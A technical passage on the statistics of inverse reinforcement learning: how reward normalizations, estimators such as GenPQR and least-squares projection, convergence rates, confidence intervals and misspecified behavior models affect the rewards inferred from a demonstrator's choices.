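To see the problem in a small case, change the two-state example so that the actions barely differ. From either state, action a leads to B with probability 0.51 and action b with probability 0.49. The reward is still 1 for being in B, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, so the values of the two states still differ by 1. The log odds of choosing a are

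0.9 × (0.51 − 0.49) × 1 = 0.018,

and the agent chooses a 50.45% of the time. An observer who assumes a state-only reward divides the estimated log odds by 0.018 to find how much better B is than A.

After 10,000 choices, the log odds have a standard error of 0.02, which gives a standard error of 1.1 in the estimated reward difference. The estimate is 2.1 if the agent chooses action a 50.95% of the time and −0.1 if it does so 49.95% of the time. The observer gets the sign wrong in about 18% of samples. When the actions always succeed, the same number of choices gives a standard error of 0.025.

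Estimating the dynamics adds further error to the inferred reward. With about 5,000 observed outcomes per action, the estimate of the 0.02 difference between the transition probabilities has a standard error of 0.01. An estimate of 0.01 would double the inferred reward difference, and about 2% of samples would give a negative estimate, which would reverse the inferred preference.

The matrix here has only one nonzero singular value, which falls from 2 when the actions always succeed to 0.04 when they barely differ. The observer should compare this value with the errors in the log odds, because the ratio of singular values equals 1 in both cases and does not reveal the problem. The ratio is more useful for two demonstrators, whose equations also contain terms that do not vanish when the actions become similar.

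A more consistent demonstrator would reveal the reward difference more precisely. For a gap of 0.018, the best temperature is about 0.0075, at which 10,000 choices would determine the reward difference with a standard error of about 0.015 if the observer knew the dynamics. At λ = 1, uncertainty about the reward difference hardly affects predictions in the same environment, since differences of −0.1 and 2.1 imply almost the same choices. It would matter if the agent gained an action that always led to B, because an agent with a difference of −0.1 would slightly avoid this action, while one with a difference of 2.1 would clearly prefer it.

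## Estimators and their rates of convergence

A state-only reward can be unique up to a constant, which gives an estimator a definite target, but a reward R(s,a) has n free parameters even when the observer knows the policy exactly. An estimator of R(s,a) therefore needs a normalization, which is a rule for selecting one of the rewards consistent with the policy. This rule determines which reward the estimate approaches as data accumulate and affects how much errors in the estimated policy distort the result.

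### Choosing a target

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes the economists' rule of fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. The observer chooses reference probabilities μ(a|s) and a function g(s), and requires

Σ_a μ(a|s)R(s,a) = g(s) in every state.

Putting all the probability on one action gives the reference-action rule, and the reference action may differ between states. Using equal probabilities and g = 0 makes the rewards in each state average to zero.

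A different rule sets the soft value of every state to zero, which gives the log-policy reward λ log π(a|s). Belomestny and colleagues propose a third rule, which picks the consistent reward with the smallest mean square, where the mean weights each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. They call this reward the canonical least-squares reward.

The table shows four rules applied to the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, where the demonstrator goes to B with probability 0.711.

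| Rule | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to A" pays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rewards average to 0 over actions | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Log-policy reward | −1.241 | −0.341 | −1.241 | −0.341 |
| Least squares | −0.672 | −0.174 | −0.224 | 0.273 |

The first three rewards differ only by a constant, and they assign all of the reward to choosing B. The least-squares reward assigns 0.448 to being in B and 0.497 to choosing it, the same split that the L2 penalty produced earlier. None of the four is the reward that generated the behavior, which assigned 1 to being in B. With more data, each estimator would converge more closely to the reward in its own row.

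A reference action can encode real knowledge, for example that doing nothing has zero reward, whereas the least-squares rule is a convention. The least-squares rule uses the demonstrator's own visit frequencies as weights, so two demonstrators with the same reward but different temperatures can have different least-squares rewards. Any of the rules works for comparing policies in the same environment.

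### Classification followed by regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns the averaging rule into an algorithm called GenPQR, short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. Its inputs are recorded transitions (s,a,s'), the discount factor, μ and g. With λ = 1, it has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and let u(s,a) be the logarithm of the predicted probability.
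2. Estimate the function Q that solves Q(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γE[Σ_b μ(b|s')Q(s',b)].
3. Return the reward R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s)Q(s,b) + g(s).

The equation in step 2 has no maximum or log-sum-exp. Its solution is the ordinary action value of an agent that follows μ and receives the reward u − g, so any method for evaluating a fixed policy can solve it. One such method, fitted Q-evaluation, starts with Q = 0 and computes the right side of the equation for each recorded transition, using the current Q and the observed next state. It then regresses these values on the states and actions to get the next Q, and repeats.

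To see why the output is a consistent reward, write m(s) for Σ_b μ(b|s)Q(s,b). Step 2 gives Q(s,a) + g(s) = u(s,a) + γE[m(s')], so the output equals

R(s,a) = u(s,a) − m(s) + γE[m(s')].

This is the log-policy reward plus a shaping term. Averaging the formula in step 3 over μ gives g(s), so the reward also satisfies the normalization.

In the two-state example with equal reference probabilities and g = 0, m is −7.91 in both states and the algorithm outputs the second row of the table. If the observer instead knows that the average reward g is 0 in A and 1 in B, the algorithm explains the same log odds by a reward of 1 for being in B.

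The function g can come from a second dataset. Suppose one hospital database records patients' conditions and treatments, while another records conditions and outcomes but not treatments. If doctors choose treatments the same way in both, the average outcome for each condition is the average reward under the doctors' policy. The observer can then set μ to that policy and g to the average outcome.

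### How well GenPQR recovers a known reward

The GenPQR experiments used a simulated environment with five-dimensional continuous states, deterministic transitions, γ = 0.9 and a reference action whose true reward is zero. The comparison below used five actions and 1,000 training trajectories of ten steps each, and averaged results over 100 random seeds. DeepPQR is an earlier neural-network method for the reference-action rule. Prediction loss measures how badly the estimated policy predicts new choices.

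| Estimate | Prediction loss | Squared error of the reward | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, policy from a classifier | 1.546 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, policy from AIRL | 1.608 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR, policy from AIRL | 1.608 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| AIRL's own state-only reward | 1.608 | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| Log-policy reward, policy from AIRL | 1.608 | 3.40 | 0.37 |

The last four rows use the same estimated policy, so they predict choices equally well, but their reward errors differ by a factor of five. Predictive accuracy is weak evidence that a method has recovered the reward. AIRL's own reward is inaccurate because the true reward depends on the action.

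DeepPQR learns future values only from transitions in which the demonstrator took the reference action, whereas GenPQR uses all transitions. The difference matters when that action is rare. With 200 trajectories and a reference action that made up 16% of choices, DeepPQR's squared error was 2.60 and GenPQR's was 0.91. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

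Another experiment, with 20 actions, tested whether separate outcome data helps. Adding 5,000 trajectories of states and outcomes to 2,500 trajectories of behavior lowered GenPQR's squared error from 0.443 to 0.210. Adding only 100 did not help, and the error was 0.452. In all these simulations, the true reward satisfies the normalization by construction, so the results show how well the methods estimate the selected reward, not whether an analyst would select the right one.

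### How policy errors reach the reward

Let E_R, E_Q and E_u be the root-mean-square errors of the reward, of the solution to the equation in step 2, and of the log-policy, averaged over the state-action pairs in the data. The error bound for GenPQR is

E_R ≤ √C × ( E_Q + (1 + γ√C' / (1 − γ)) × E_u ).

C is the largest ratio of a reference probability μ(a|s) to the demonstrator's probability π(a|s). If the demonstrator takes the reference action 1% of the time in some state, C is 100 and √C is 10. If μ is the demonstrator's own policy, C is 1. C' combines C with two similar ratios, which measure how well the recorded states cover those that an agent following μ would visit.

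Even when both constants equal 1, the bound multiplies the log-policy error by 1/(1 − γ). Errors at a reference action can grow by the same factor as they accumulate over future states.

With fitted Q-evaluation and N transitions, the bound becomes, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

( √(CC') / (1 − γ) ) × ( ε + √(d_Q/N) + √(d_π/(N p_min)) ).

Here d_Q and d_π measure the complexity of the regression and classification models, roughly their numbers of free parameters. The bound depends on p_min, the smallest action probability, because the logarithm of a rare action's probability is hard to estimate. The term ε measures how poorly the regression model can represent the functions that the repeated regressions produce, and it does not shrink with more data. If ε is zero and the models' complexity stays fixed, the error falls as 1/√N and the squared error as 1/N.

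### Projection onto the least-squares reward

Belomestny and colleagues also fit the policy first. Their estimator takes γ, λ, one long trajectory of N state-action pairs, a class of candidate policies, and a penalty on complicated policies. It first chooses the policy π̂ in the class that maximizes the penalized likelihood of the observed actions. It then computes λ log π̂(a|s) and removes the part that a shaping term can reproduce. It returns π̂ and the remaining reward.

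The second step is an orthogonal projection. Picture each reward as a point in a space where squared distance is the mean squared difference over the demonstrator's visits. The shaping terms form a flat subspace of this space, and the consistent set is a parallel copy of it that passes through the log-policy reward. The least-squares reward is the point of the consistent set closest to zero. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so replacing the true log-policy with an estimate cannot move the least-squares reward farther than it moves the log-policy reward:

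E_R ≤ λE_u.

The main statistical advantage of the least-squares rule is that its bound lacks the 1/(1 − γ) factor in the GenPQR bound. If the true policy belongs to a policy class with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error falls as 1/N up to logarithmic factors.

This guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the true transition probabilities and visit frequencies, which are needed to compute the projection exactly. Estimating the projection from observed transitions is awkward because the expectation over next states appears inside a square. If the analyst replaces E[v(s')] with v at the one observed next state, the square grows on average by γ² times the variance of v(s'). The minimization would then favor functions that vary little between possible next states, regardless of what the demonstrator did.

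A second algorithm by Belomestny and colleagues avoids this bias. It represents functions of the state by p basis functions, such as polynomials or splines, and processes a second, independent trajectory one transition at a time. It updates auxiliary estimates of the required averages quickly and the coefficients of v slowly, so that the averages are nearly settled each time the coefficients change. This computable version has a much weaker guarantee than the exact projection. Its error bound adds a term of order 1/√N for the step-by-step updates and a term for the limited basis, which falls only as p grows. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9, and constants that can grow quickly with p.

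### How smoothness and dimension set the rate

A model with a fixed number of parameters may not contain the true policy. Belomestny and colleagues therefore also analyze sparse neural networks that grow with the sample. They assume that the state is a point in a d-dimensional cube and that the soft action values have smoothness b, which roughly means that they have b bounded derivatives. With high probability and for large enough N, the squared error of the exact least-squares estimate is at most of order

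K^(2d/(2b+d)) × ( λ²kτ / N )^(2b/(2b+d)),

apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term of order λ²τ/N. K bounds the size of the action values and their derivatives, and k is the number of actions. The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the process has nearly forgotten where it started. Neighboring observations on a trajectory carry overlapping information, so N of them are worth about N/τ independent ones.

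A simpler estimator shows where the exponent comes from. It divides the cube into cells of width h and fits a separate polynomial in each. For a function of smoothness b, the fit is off by about h^b, which contributes about h^(2b) to the squared error. Each cell contains about Nh^d observations, so random error contributes about 1/(Nh^d). The two contributions are equal when h = N^(−1/(2b+d)), and the squared error is then of order N^(−2b/(2b+d)).

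| Smoothness b | State dimension d | Exponent of 1/N | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.4 times as much |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 2 | 10 | 0.29 | 11 times |
| 1 | 10 | 0.17 | 64 times |

A model with a fixed number of parameters needs only twice as much data. With many state variables, the flexible estimate improves slowly unless the action values are very smooth.

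No estimator can do much better in the worst case. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

K^(2d/(2b+d)) × ( λ²k / N )^(2b/(2b+d)),

which has the same dependence on N, K, λ and k. It assumes that every action can lead to every region of the cube with a probability density between two positive limits. It applies to targets with a shaping function that the observer fixes in advance, such as the log-policy reward, whose shaping function is zero. The upper bound covers the log-policy reward too, because the projection argument starts by bounding its error, so for that target the bounds match up to τ and logarithmic factors. The least-squares reward has a shaping function that depends on the unknown policy, and the lower bound does not formally cover it.

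### Linear rewards

When the reward is linear in d features, the observer estimates only d weights, and the number of state variables no longer determines the rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyze the estimator that minimizes the dual loss of maximum causal entropy IRL, using M independent trajectories with a finite horizon and no discounting. They assume that the Hessian of the loss has full rank, which makes the weights identifiable.

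Write θ for the weights that minimize the loss with unlimited data, θ̂ for the estimate and H for the Hessian at θ. They measure the error as

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ).

This measure counts an error in the weights more heavily the more it changes behavior. Dividing the measure by λ gives a quantity within constant factors of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory distributions under the two sets of weights. A small value guarantees good predictions in the same environment, but individual weights can still be far off if they hardly affect behavior.

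The rate follows from a short calculation. The loss computed from a sample differs from the true loss only by −θ·Δ, apart from a constant, where Δ is the difference between the sample's average feature totals and their expectation. Setting the gradient to zero gives HΔθ ≈ Δ near the minimum, with Δθ = θ̂ − θ, so the error measure is about ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ. The covariance of Δ is Σ/M, where Σ is the covariance of the feature totals of a single trajectory. The expected error is therefore about

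d_* / M, with d_* = trace(ΣH⁻¹).

The number d_* is called the effective dimension. The calculation treats the curvature of the loss as constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the curvature changes slowly enough for the result to hold in finite samples. Once M exceeds a threshold, the squared error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

d_* log(1/δ)/M + B² log²(1/δ)/(hM²),

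where B bounds the length of a trajectory's vector of feature totals and h is the smallest eigenvalue of H.

The result also holds if no weights reproduce the demonstrator exactly. In that case, θ is the set of weights that comes closest, and more data cannot remove all of the divergence from the demonstrator.

### Why earlier rates were slower

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a bound on the gap between the achieved loss and the best possible loss that falls as 1/M, where M is the number of trajectories. In the earlier results they compare it with, the gap fell as 1/√M and grew with the square of the horizon. Reducing the gap tenfold takes about 10 times as many trajectories at the new rate and 100 times as many at the old one.

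The loss gap shrinks faster when the analysis uses the curvature of the loss. The gap is at most (θ̂ − θ)·Δ, where Δ is of order 1/√M. If the weights are only known to be bounded, this product is also of order 1/√M. Near a curved minimum, θ̂ − θ is itself of order 1/√M, so the product is of order 1/M. The weights still converge at the usual rate of 1/√M, and their squared error at 1/M.

The same authors' earlier result on recovering the weights also required the demonstrator to visit every state with some minimum frequency. The new theorem does not, because H already accounts for how often the demonstrator's choices reveal each combination of weights.

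### The gap under random transitions

If the dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator's reward is linear in the assumed form, d_* equals λd. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound. Even if the observer already knows the true weights to within an arbitrarily small neighborhood, every estimator has a squared error of at least order λd/M with probability at least 1/2 for some weights in that neighborhood.

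Random transitions can raise d_* above λd because chance adds variation to the feature totals. Suppose that, with λ = 1, a demonstrator chooses once between a safe option with a feature total of 0 and a fair coin toss with a total of 0 or 2. The feature's weight is 0, so the demonstrator tosses half the time. The variance of the total is 0.75 and the curvature H is 0.25, which gives d_* = 3. If the toss always gave 1, the variance would be 0.25 and d_* would be 1. Matching average feature totals therefore takes three times as many trajectories with the random toss, or 11 times as many if the demonstrator tosses 90% of the time.

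An observer of this demonstrator could ignore how the coin landed and count how often the demonstrator chose to toss it. Maximum likelihood does this, because it uses only the probabilities of the actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could reach the lower bound in general when the reward model is correct. But its loss can be nonconvex when transitions are random, and it is not known whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally practical, even in small finite environments.

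Fitting a reward is also not always the best way to imitate. With deterministic dynamics, fitting a d-dimensional linear reward and directly fitting a correct d-dimensional policy model both give a divergence of order d/M. Fitting a reward works better when simple preferences produce a complicated policy, while fitting a policy model works better when the policy is simple but no reward in the chosen class produces it.

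### Confidence intervals for functions of the reward

An analyst with one dataset needs to know how large the error might be, not just how fast it shrinks. Van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals for quantities that depend on an unobserved reward, such as the expected return of a new policy. The results here come from the November 2026 version of their paper, which first appeared in December 2025.

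A plug-in estimator uses flexible methods to estimate the policy and the value function, then inserts these estimates into the formula for the quantity of interest. Its bias usually shrinks more slowly than its random error, so an interval based only on the random error is centered in the wrong place.

To remove most of this bias, van der Laan and colleagues add a correction. Suppose the target is the return of a fixed policy e(a|s) under the log-policy reward. Let u = log π̂ be the estimated reward, Q and V the estimated values of e under u, and w(s) the estimated ratio of discounted visits to s under e to visits in the data. The correction is the average over recorded transitions of

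w(s) × [ (e(a|s)/π̂(a|s)) × ( u(s,a) + γV(s') − Q(s,a) ) + e(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1 ],

multiplied by nothing else and added to the plug-in estimate. The expression in the inner parentheses averages to zero if Q is correct for the reward u, so it corrects errors in the values. The last two terms average to zero if π̂ is correct. If π̂ overstates the probability of an action that e often takes, the estimated reward for that action is too high. The ratio e/π̂ then averages less than 1, which lowers the estimate.

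The corrected estimate is approximately normal around the true value, with an error of order 1/√M, and no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. This holds even if the ingredients converge more slowly, provided that the error of the log-policy shrinks faster than M^(−1/4) and certain products of errors shrink faster than M^(−1/2). Because the second condition concerns products, a good estimate of one ingredient can make up for a poor estimate of another. Under the rate of Belomestny and colleagues, the log-policy condition holds if b is greater than d/2, so with ten state variables the action values would need more than five bounded derivatives. The theory also requires every action to have at least some minimum probability and uses separate parts of the data to estimate the ingredients and the correction.

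Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method in simulations with two continuous state variables and four actions. They estimated the value of a fixed policy and the value of a soft-optimal agent under changed choice conditions. Coverage is the share of 300 simulated datasets in which the nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

| Target | Sample size | Plug-in bias | Corrected bias | Coverage |
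|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Soft-optimal agent | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Soft-optimal agent | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Soft-optimal agent | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

At the largest sample size, the plug-in estimate for the fixed policy had a standard deviation of 0.048, well below its bias of 0.082. An interval extending 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate would contain the true value only about 60% of the time.

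### Two applications

Van der Laan and colleagues then reanalyzed two classic economic datasets. The first covers 731 illness episodes of employed people in the United States in 1987, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. If they could not see a doctor during the first three days, the expected discounted number of visits at γ = 0.95 would fall by 0.225 (95% interval 0.197 to 0.253).

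The restriction would also raise the expected return under the log-policy reward by 0.379 (0.285 to 0.473). This does not mean that patients would be better off, because the return leaves out the entropy bonus, or in the economists' version the private bonuses that lead a person to choose a visit on a particular day. When these are included, removing an option can never help an agent that chooses optimally among the rest.

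The second dataset records the yearly choice of 2,104 couples between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilization. Removing sterilization would change the expected discounted number of births by only −0.004 (−0.019 to 0.011), because most of the couples affected would switch to temporary contraception.

The intervals cover sampling error for a given discount factor and normalization. In the illness data, van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. The estimated reward for staying home without seeing a doctor at the start of an illness was 0.176 at γ = 0.90 and 0.859 at γ = 0.99. The interval at γ = 0.90 ran from −0.077 to 0.429, so the assumed discount factor mattered more than the sampling error. The effect of the restriction on the expected return was far more stable, between 0.379 and 0.409 across the three discount factors tested.

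### Estimating the whole consistent set

An observer can avoid choosing a normalization by estimating the whole set of rewards consistent with the demonstrator's behavior. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an optimal demonstrator with a horizon of T steps. The rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step.

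The Hausdorff distance compares the true and estimated sets of consistent rewards. It is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the closest reward in the other, where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any step, state and action. If the Hausdorff distance is at most ε, every reward in the true set has a counterpart within ε in the estimated set, and vice versa.

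The main analysis takes the demonstrator's policy as known and gives the observer a simulator that can start from any state and action. The algorithm draws one transition for every combination of step, state and action, updates the estimated transition probabilities and repeats until its error bound falls below ε. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ in an environment with n states and k actions, it needs a number of samples of order

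( T³nk / ε² ) × ( log(1/δ) + n ),

up to logarithmic factors. Metelli and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. If the transition probabilities do not change over time, T² replaces T³ in both results.

The second factor has an extra n because the observer is estimating a set of rewards. For a single reward, the observer needs the expected value of only one function of the next state. The Hausdorff distance covers every reward and hence every value function, so the observer has to learn the whole distribution over next states. At a fixed δ, doubling the number of states eventually quadruples the number of samples.

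These rates are not directly comparable with those for a soft-optimal demonstrator. Here the target is a set, the error is the worst over all state-action pairs, the samples come from a simulator, and it matters only which actions the demonstrator uses, not how often it uses them. Belomestny and colleagues cite work by Zhao, Wang and Bai that studies a similar target from recorded data, under assumptions about how well the data cover the environment.

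Restricting the reward can make the set harder to estimate. In an example from Metelli and colleagues, one action leads to a good or a bad state with probability 1/2 each, while the demonstrator's action leads to the good state with probability slightly above 1/2. A state-only reward of 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one makes the demonstrator's choice optimal. If the estimate of that second probability falls slightly below 1/2, every state-only reward in the estimated set must be at least as high in the bad state as in the good one. The closest such reward differs from the true one by 1, however small the estimation error. The unrestricted set changes only slightly, because a small reward for the action itself can explain the same choice.

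## What is inferred when the behavior model is wrong

Every estimator so far infers rewards by inverting an assumed behavior model. If the demonstrator chooses by a different rule, more data make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. This also raises the objection that a softmax agent may seem to reveal more about its rewards than an optimal one only because the observer has assumed a formula for its mistakes.

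### What the formula contributes

Suppose a person picks A over B 60% of the time and A over C 99.9% of the time. A softmax with λ = 1 converts these frequencies into value gaps of 0.41 and 6.91. Another common model adds normally distributed noise to each comparison. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives gaps of 0.25 and 3.09. The two models use different units, but the ratio of the second gap to the first also differs, at 17 under the softmax and 12 under normal noise.

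The ratio matters for decisions under risk, such as a choice between a sure B and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.93 and C with probability 0.07. Under the softmax, the lottery is worth 0.48 less than A on average and B is worth 0.41 less, so B is better. Under normal noise, the lottery is worth 0.22 less and B 0.25 less, so the lottery is better.

The objection therefore holds for the sizes of the gaps, which depend on both the assumed formula and the frequencies, but not for the ranking of A above B above C, which follows from any model in which better options are more likely to be chosen.

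If the reward R(s,a) is unrestricted, the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models both fit every policy that gives all actions positive probability. Behavior in one environment therefore cannot refute either model or favor one over the other, no matter how long we observe the demonstrator.

### Restrictions that make a model testable

Restricting the reward makes it possible to refute the behavior model. With 100 states and five actions, a policy has 400 independent probabilities. If the reward is linear in ten features, the model has only ten weights to fit them, so it cannot fit most policies.

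Assuming a state-only reward also has testable consequences, but they cannot distinguish the two models. For the same value function, the rewards inferred under the two models differ only by a function of the state, so if one is state-only, the other is too. Therefore, if no state-only reward explains a policy under one model, none explains it under the other.

To tell the models apart, the observer needs to know how rewards in different states compare. In the L and R example, suppose the observer knows that both moves from the start give the same reward, and that the better action in R gives the same reward as each action in L. The Boltzmann-rational model then predicts an even split between L and R, but the MCE agent chooses L 65% of the time.

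A failed test does not identify the faulty assumption. The reward may depend on something the observer left out, the temperature may vary between states, or the demonstrator may not follow a softmax at all.

### Which mistakes are harmless

A wrong model can still lead to a useful reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines when this happens using two functions from rewards to policies: the observer's model f and the demonstrator's actual rule g. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if R_h is always equivalent to R*. The definition also requires f to identify rewards up to equivalence when the demonstrator actually follows f, and to be able to produce every policy that g can.

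The paper calls two rewards equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. It proves that two rewards give the same ranking if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

Most of the results follow from the lemma that f is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In that case, f(R_h) = g(R*) = f(t(R*)). Since f identifies rewards up to equivalence, R_h is equivalent to t(R*) and therefore to R*. For the converse, let t(R) be a reward that the observer would infer from g(R).

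Shaping and successor redistribution do not change a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy, and multiplying the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature. By the lemma, a wrong temperature is therefore the only mistake that preserves the ranking of policies. The true temperature may depend on the demonstrator's reward function, but it must be the same in every state.

| Assumed model | Correct optimal policies if the demonstrator | Correct ranking of all policies if the demonstrator |
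|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using every optimal action | follows the model exactly | follows the model exactly, in an environment with one state and two actions |
| Boltzmann-rational | gives every action positive probability and the optimal actions the highest | is Boltzmann-rational at any temperature |
| MCE | acts like an MCE agent whose reward has the same optimal policies | is an MCE agent at any temperature |

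The middle row includes many demonstrators who do not follow a softmax. For example, in the single state with rewards of 3, 2 and 0, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.3 chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with λ = 1 infers that the first action is worth 2.08 more than each of the others. The observer identifies the best action correctly but wrongly concludes that the other two are equally good. A Boltzmann-rational agent whose temperature varies between states also reveals the correct optimal policy, but not the correct ranking.

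The class excludes MCE agents, which may favor a suboptimal action.

The optimality model tolerates no mistakes under either standard, because the inferred reward makes exactly the observed actions optimal. If the demonstrator uses anything other than the full set of optimal actions in even one state, the inferred optimal policies change. This standard is strict, since leaving out one of two tied actions counts as a failure.

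### Slightly wrong discount factors and dynamics

The same paper proves that none of the three models is robust to wrong transition dynamics. It also proves that none is robust to a wrong discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect the next state. It suggests that small errors would presumably lead to similar policies, but leaves that question open.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward with a distance between rewards. For each reward, they consider all rewards that differ from it by shaping and successor redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares, and scale it to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the distance between their scaled versions. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order,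 and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other.

If the behavior model assumes the wrong temperature, the distance between the inferred reward and the true reward is still 0. If it assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics, no bound below 0.5 on this distance can be guaranteed, however small the error. Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor.

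A student can skip a course for a reward of 0, or take it and receive one reward now and another one step later. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9, and rewards of −1 now and 1.667 later, the course is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1.667 = 0.5, so the student takes it 62% of the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 can fit this behavior with any pair of rewards for which the first plus 0.89 times the second equals 0.5. One such pair is 89.5 now and −100 later. With the student's own discount factor, this pair makes the course worth 89.5 − 90 = −0.5, which reverses the preference.

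The reversal requires rewards far larger than the preference they explain. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of the course by 0.01 times the later reward, so it reverses a preference of 0.5 only if the inferred later loss exceeds 50.

The observer can also avoid such rewards by using the log-policy reward, which can be computed without knowing the discount factor or the dynamics. For an MCE demonstrator, this reward ranks all policies correctly under the true discount factor and dynamics. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the observer can get a reward with the same property by subtracting the largest log probability in each state from the log-policy reward.

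This choice does not help an observer who then plans with the wrong discount factor. A student who gives up 89.5 now to gain 100 later also takes the course 62% of the time. At γ = 0.89, the course would be worth −0.5 to this student and 0.48 to the first one, but the observer cannot tell the two students apart from their choices.

Wrong dynamics cause similar problems through successor redistribution. In a gridworld from Skalse and Abate, an agent that steps right on a slippery floor moves right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. An observer who wrongly believes the floor is dry expects every step to go straight. Under those dynamics, the first reward favors stepping right and the second discourages it. This example cannot arise if the reward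 has the form R(s,a), but large shaping terms can still magnify errors in the dynamics.

Skalse and Abate also prove that under any continuous behavioral model, small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. If a demonstrator is nearly indifferent, a tiny change in the choice probabilities can reverse the inferred preferences. In the two-state example, choosing B 50.1% of the time implies the opposite preference to choosing it 49.9% of the time. Requiring the reward function to have a minimum size doesn't exclude such cases, because shaping can account for almost all of that size. If the observer could bound the reward's size from below and above after removing shaping, small policy errors would cause only small reward errors.

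### The best approximation and its limits

A misspecified model still has a well-defined best fit. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood selects the weights that minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the model's policy, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

If the MCE model uses a linear reward and finite weights minimize the dual loss, the fitted policy matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, whatever rule the demonstrator follows. If the true reward is also linear in those features, the policy earns the same expected true reward as the demonstrator. This is a strong reason to use the model for imitation, but a good fit does not guarantee that the inferred preferences are accurate.

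Suppose another student, who plans with a discount factor of 0.5, can take a course that costs 1 now and brings a benefit of 1.5 later. The course is worth −0.25 to this student, who takes it 43.8% of the time if λ = 1. An observer who knows the cost but assumes γ = 0.9 infers a benefit of 0.833. This model fits the choices perfectly and implies that skipping the course is better. With the true benefit, however, the course is worth 0.35 at γ = 0.9, so an adviser who considers 0.9 the right discount factor should recommend it.

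Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give conditions under which such errors stay in proportion to the error in the model. They assume that the weights are identifiable and that log π(a|s) is strongly concave in the weights, so that it curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. Let θ̃ be the inferred weights, θ* the true ones, and D the average KL divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the model's policy at the true weights. With unlimited data, the bound is

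|θ̃ − θ*|² ≤ 2D/c.

The inferred weights θ̃ minimize the divergence. Because of the curvature, the divergence at θ* exceeds this minimum by at least (c/2)|θ̃ − θ*|². The minimum cannot be negative, so the excess is at most D.

In the student example, D is 0.045 and c is 0.196 over the relevant range, so the bound on the squared error is 0.456. The actual squared error is (1.5 − 0.833)² = 0.444. So even when the policies diverge only slightly, the reward error can be large enough to change the recommendation.

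For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues also bound D itself, by

2kR_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where k is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this gives 9.1. A model that predicted uniformly random choice would have a divergence of at most log 5 ≈ 1.6, so the bound guarantees little in this case.

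Without the concavity assumption, arbitrarily similar policies can lead to very different inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues prove this by constructing a demonstrator whose behavior differs from the model's only at the actions in the dataset. In their example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1. For a small range of rewards, it is a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the observed one than the model predicts. They argue that such a demonstrator is unlikely in practice.

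The positive bound of Hong and colleagues is compatible with the negative results of Skalse and Abate because the bound requires positive curvature in every direction, while shaping produces directions with no curvature. The reversal in the first student example is a change along one of those directions. Skalse and Abate also criticize using squared distance to compare rewards, because a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite order.

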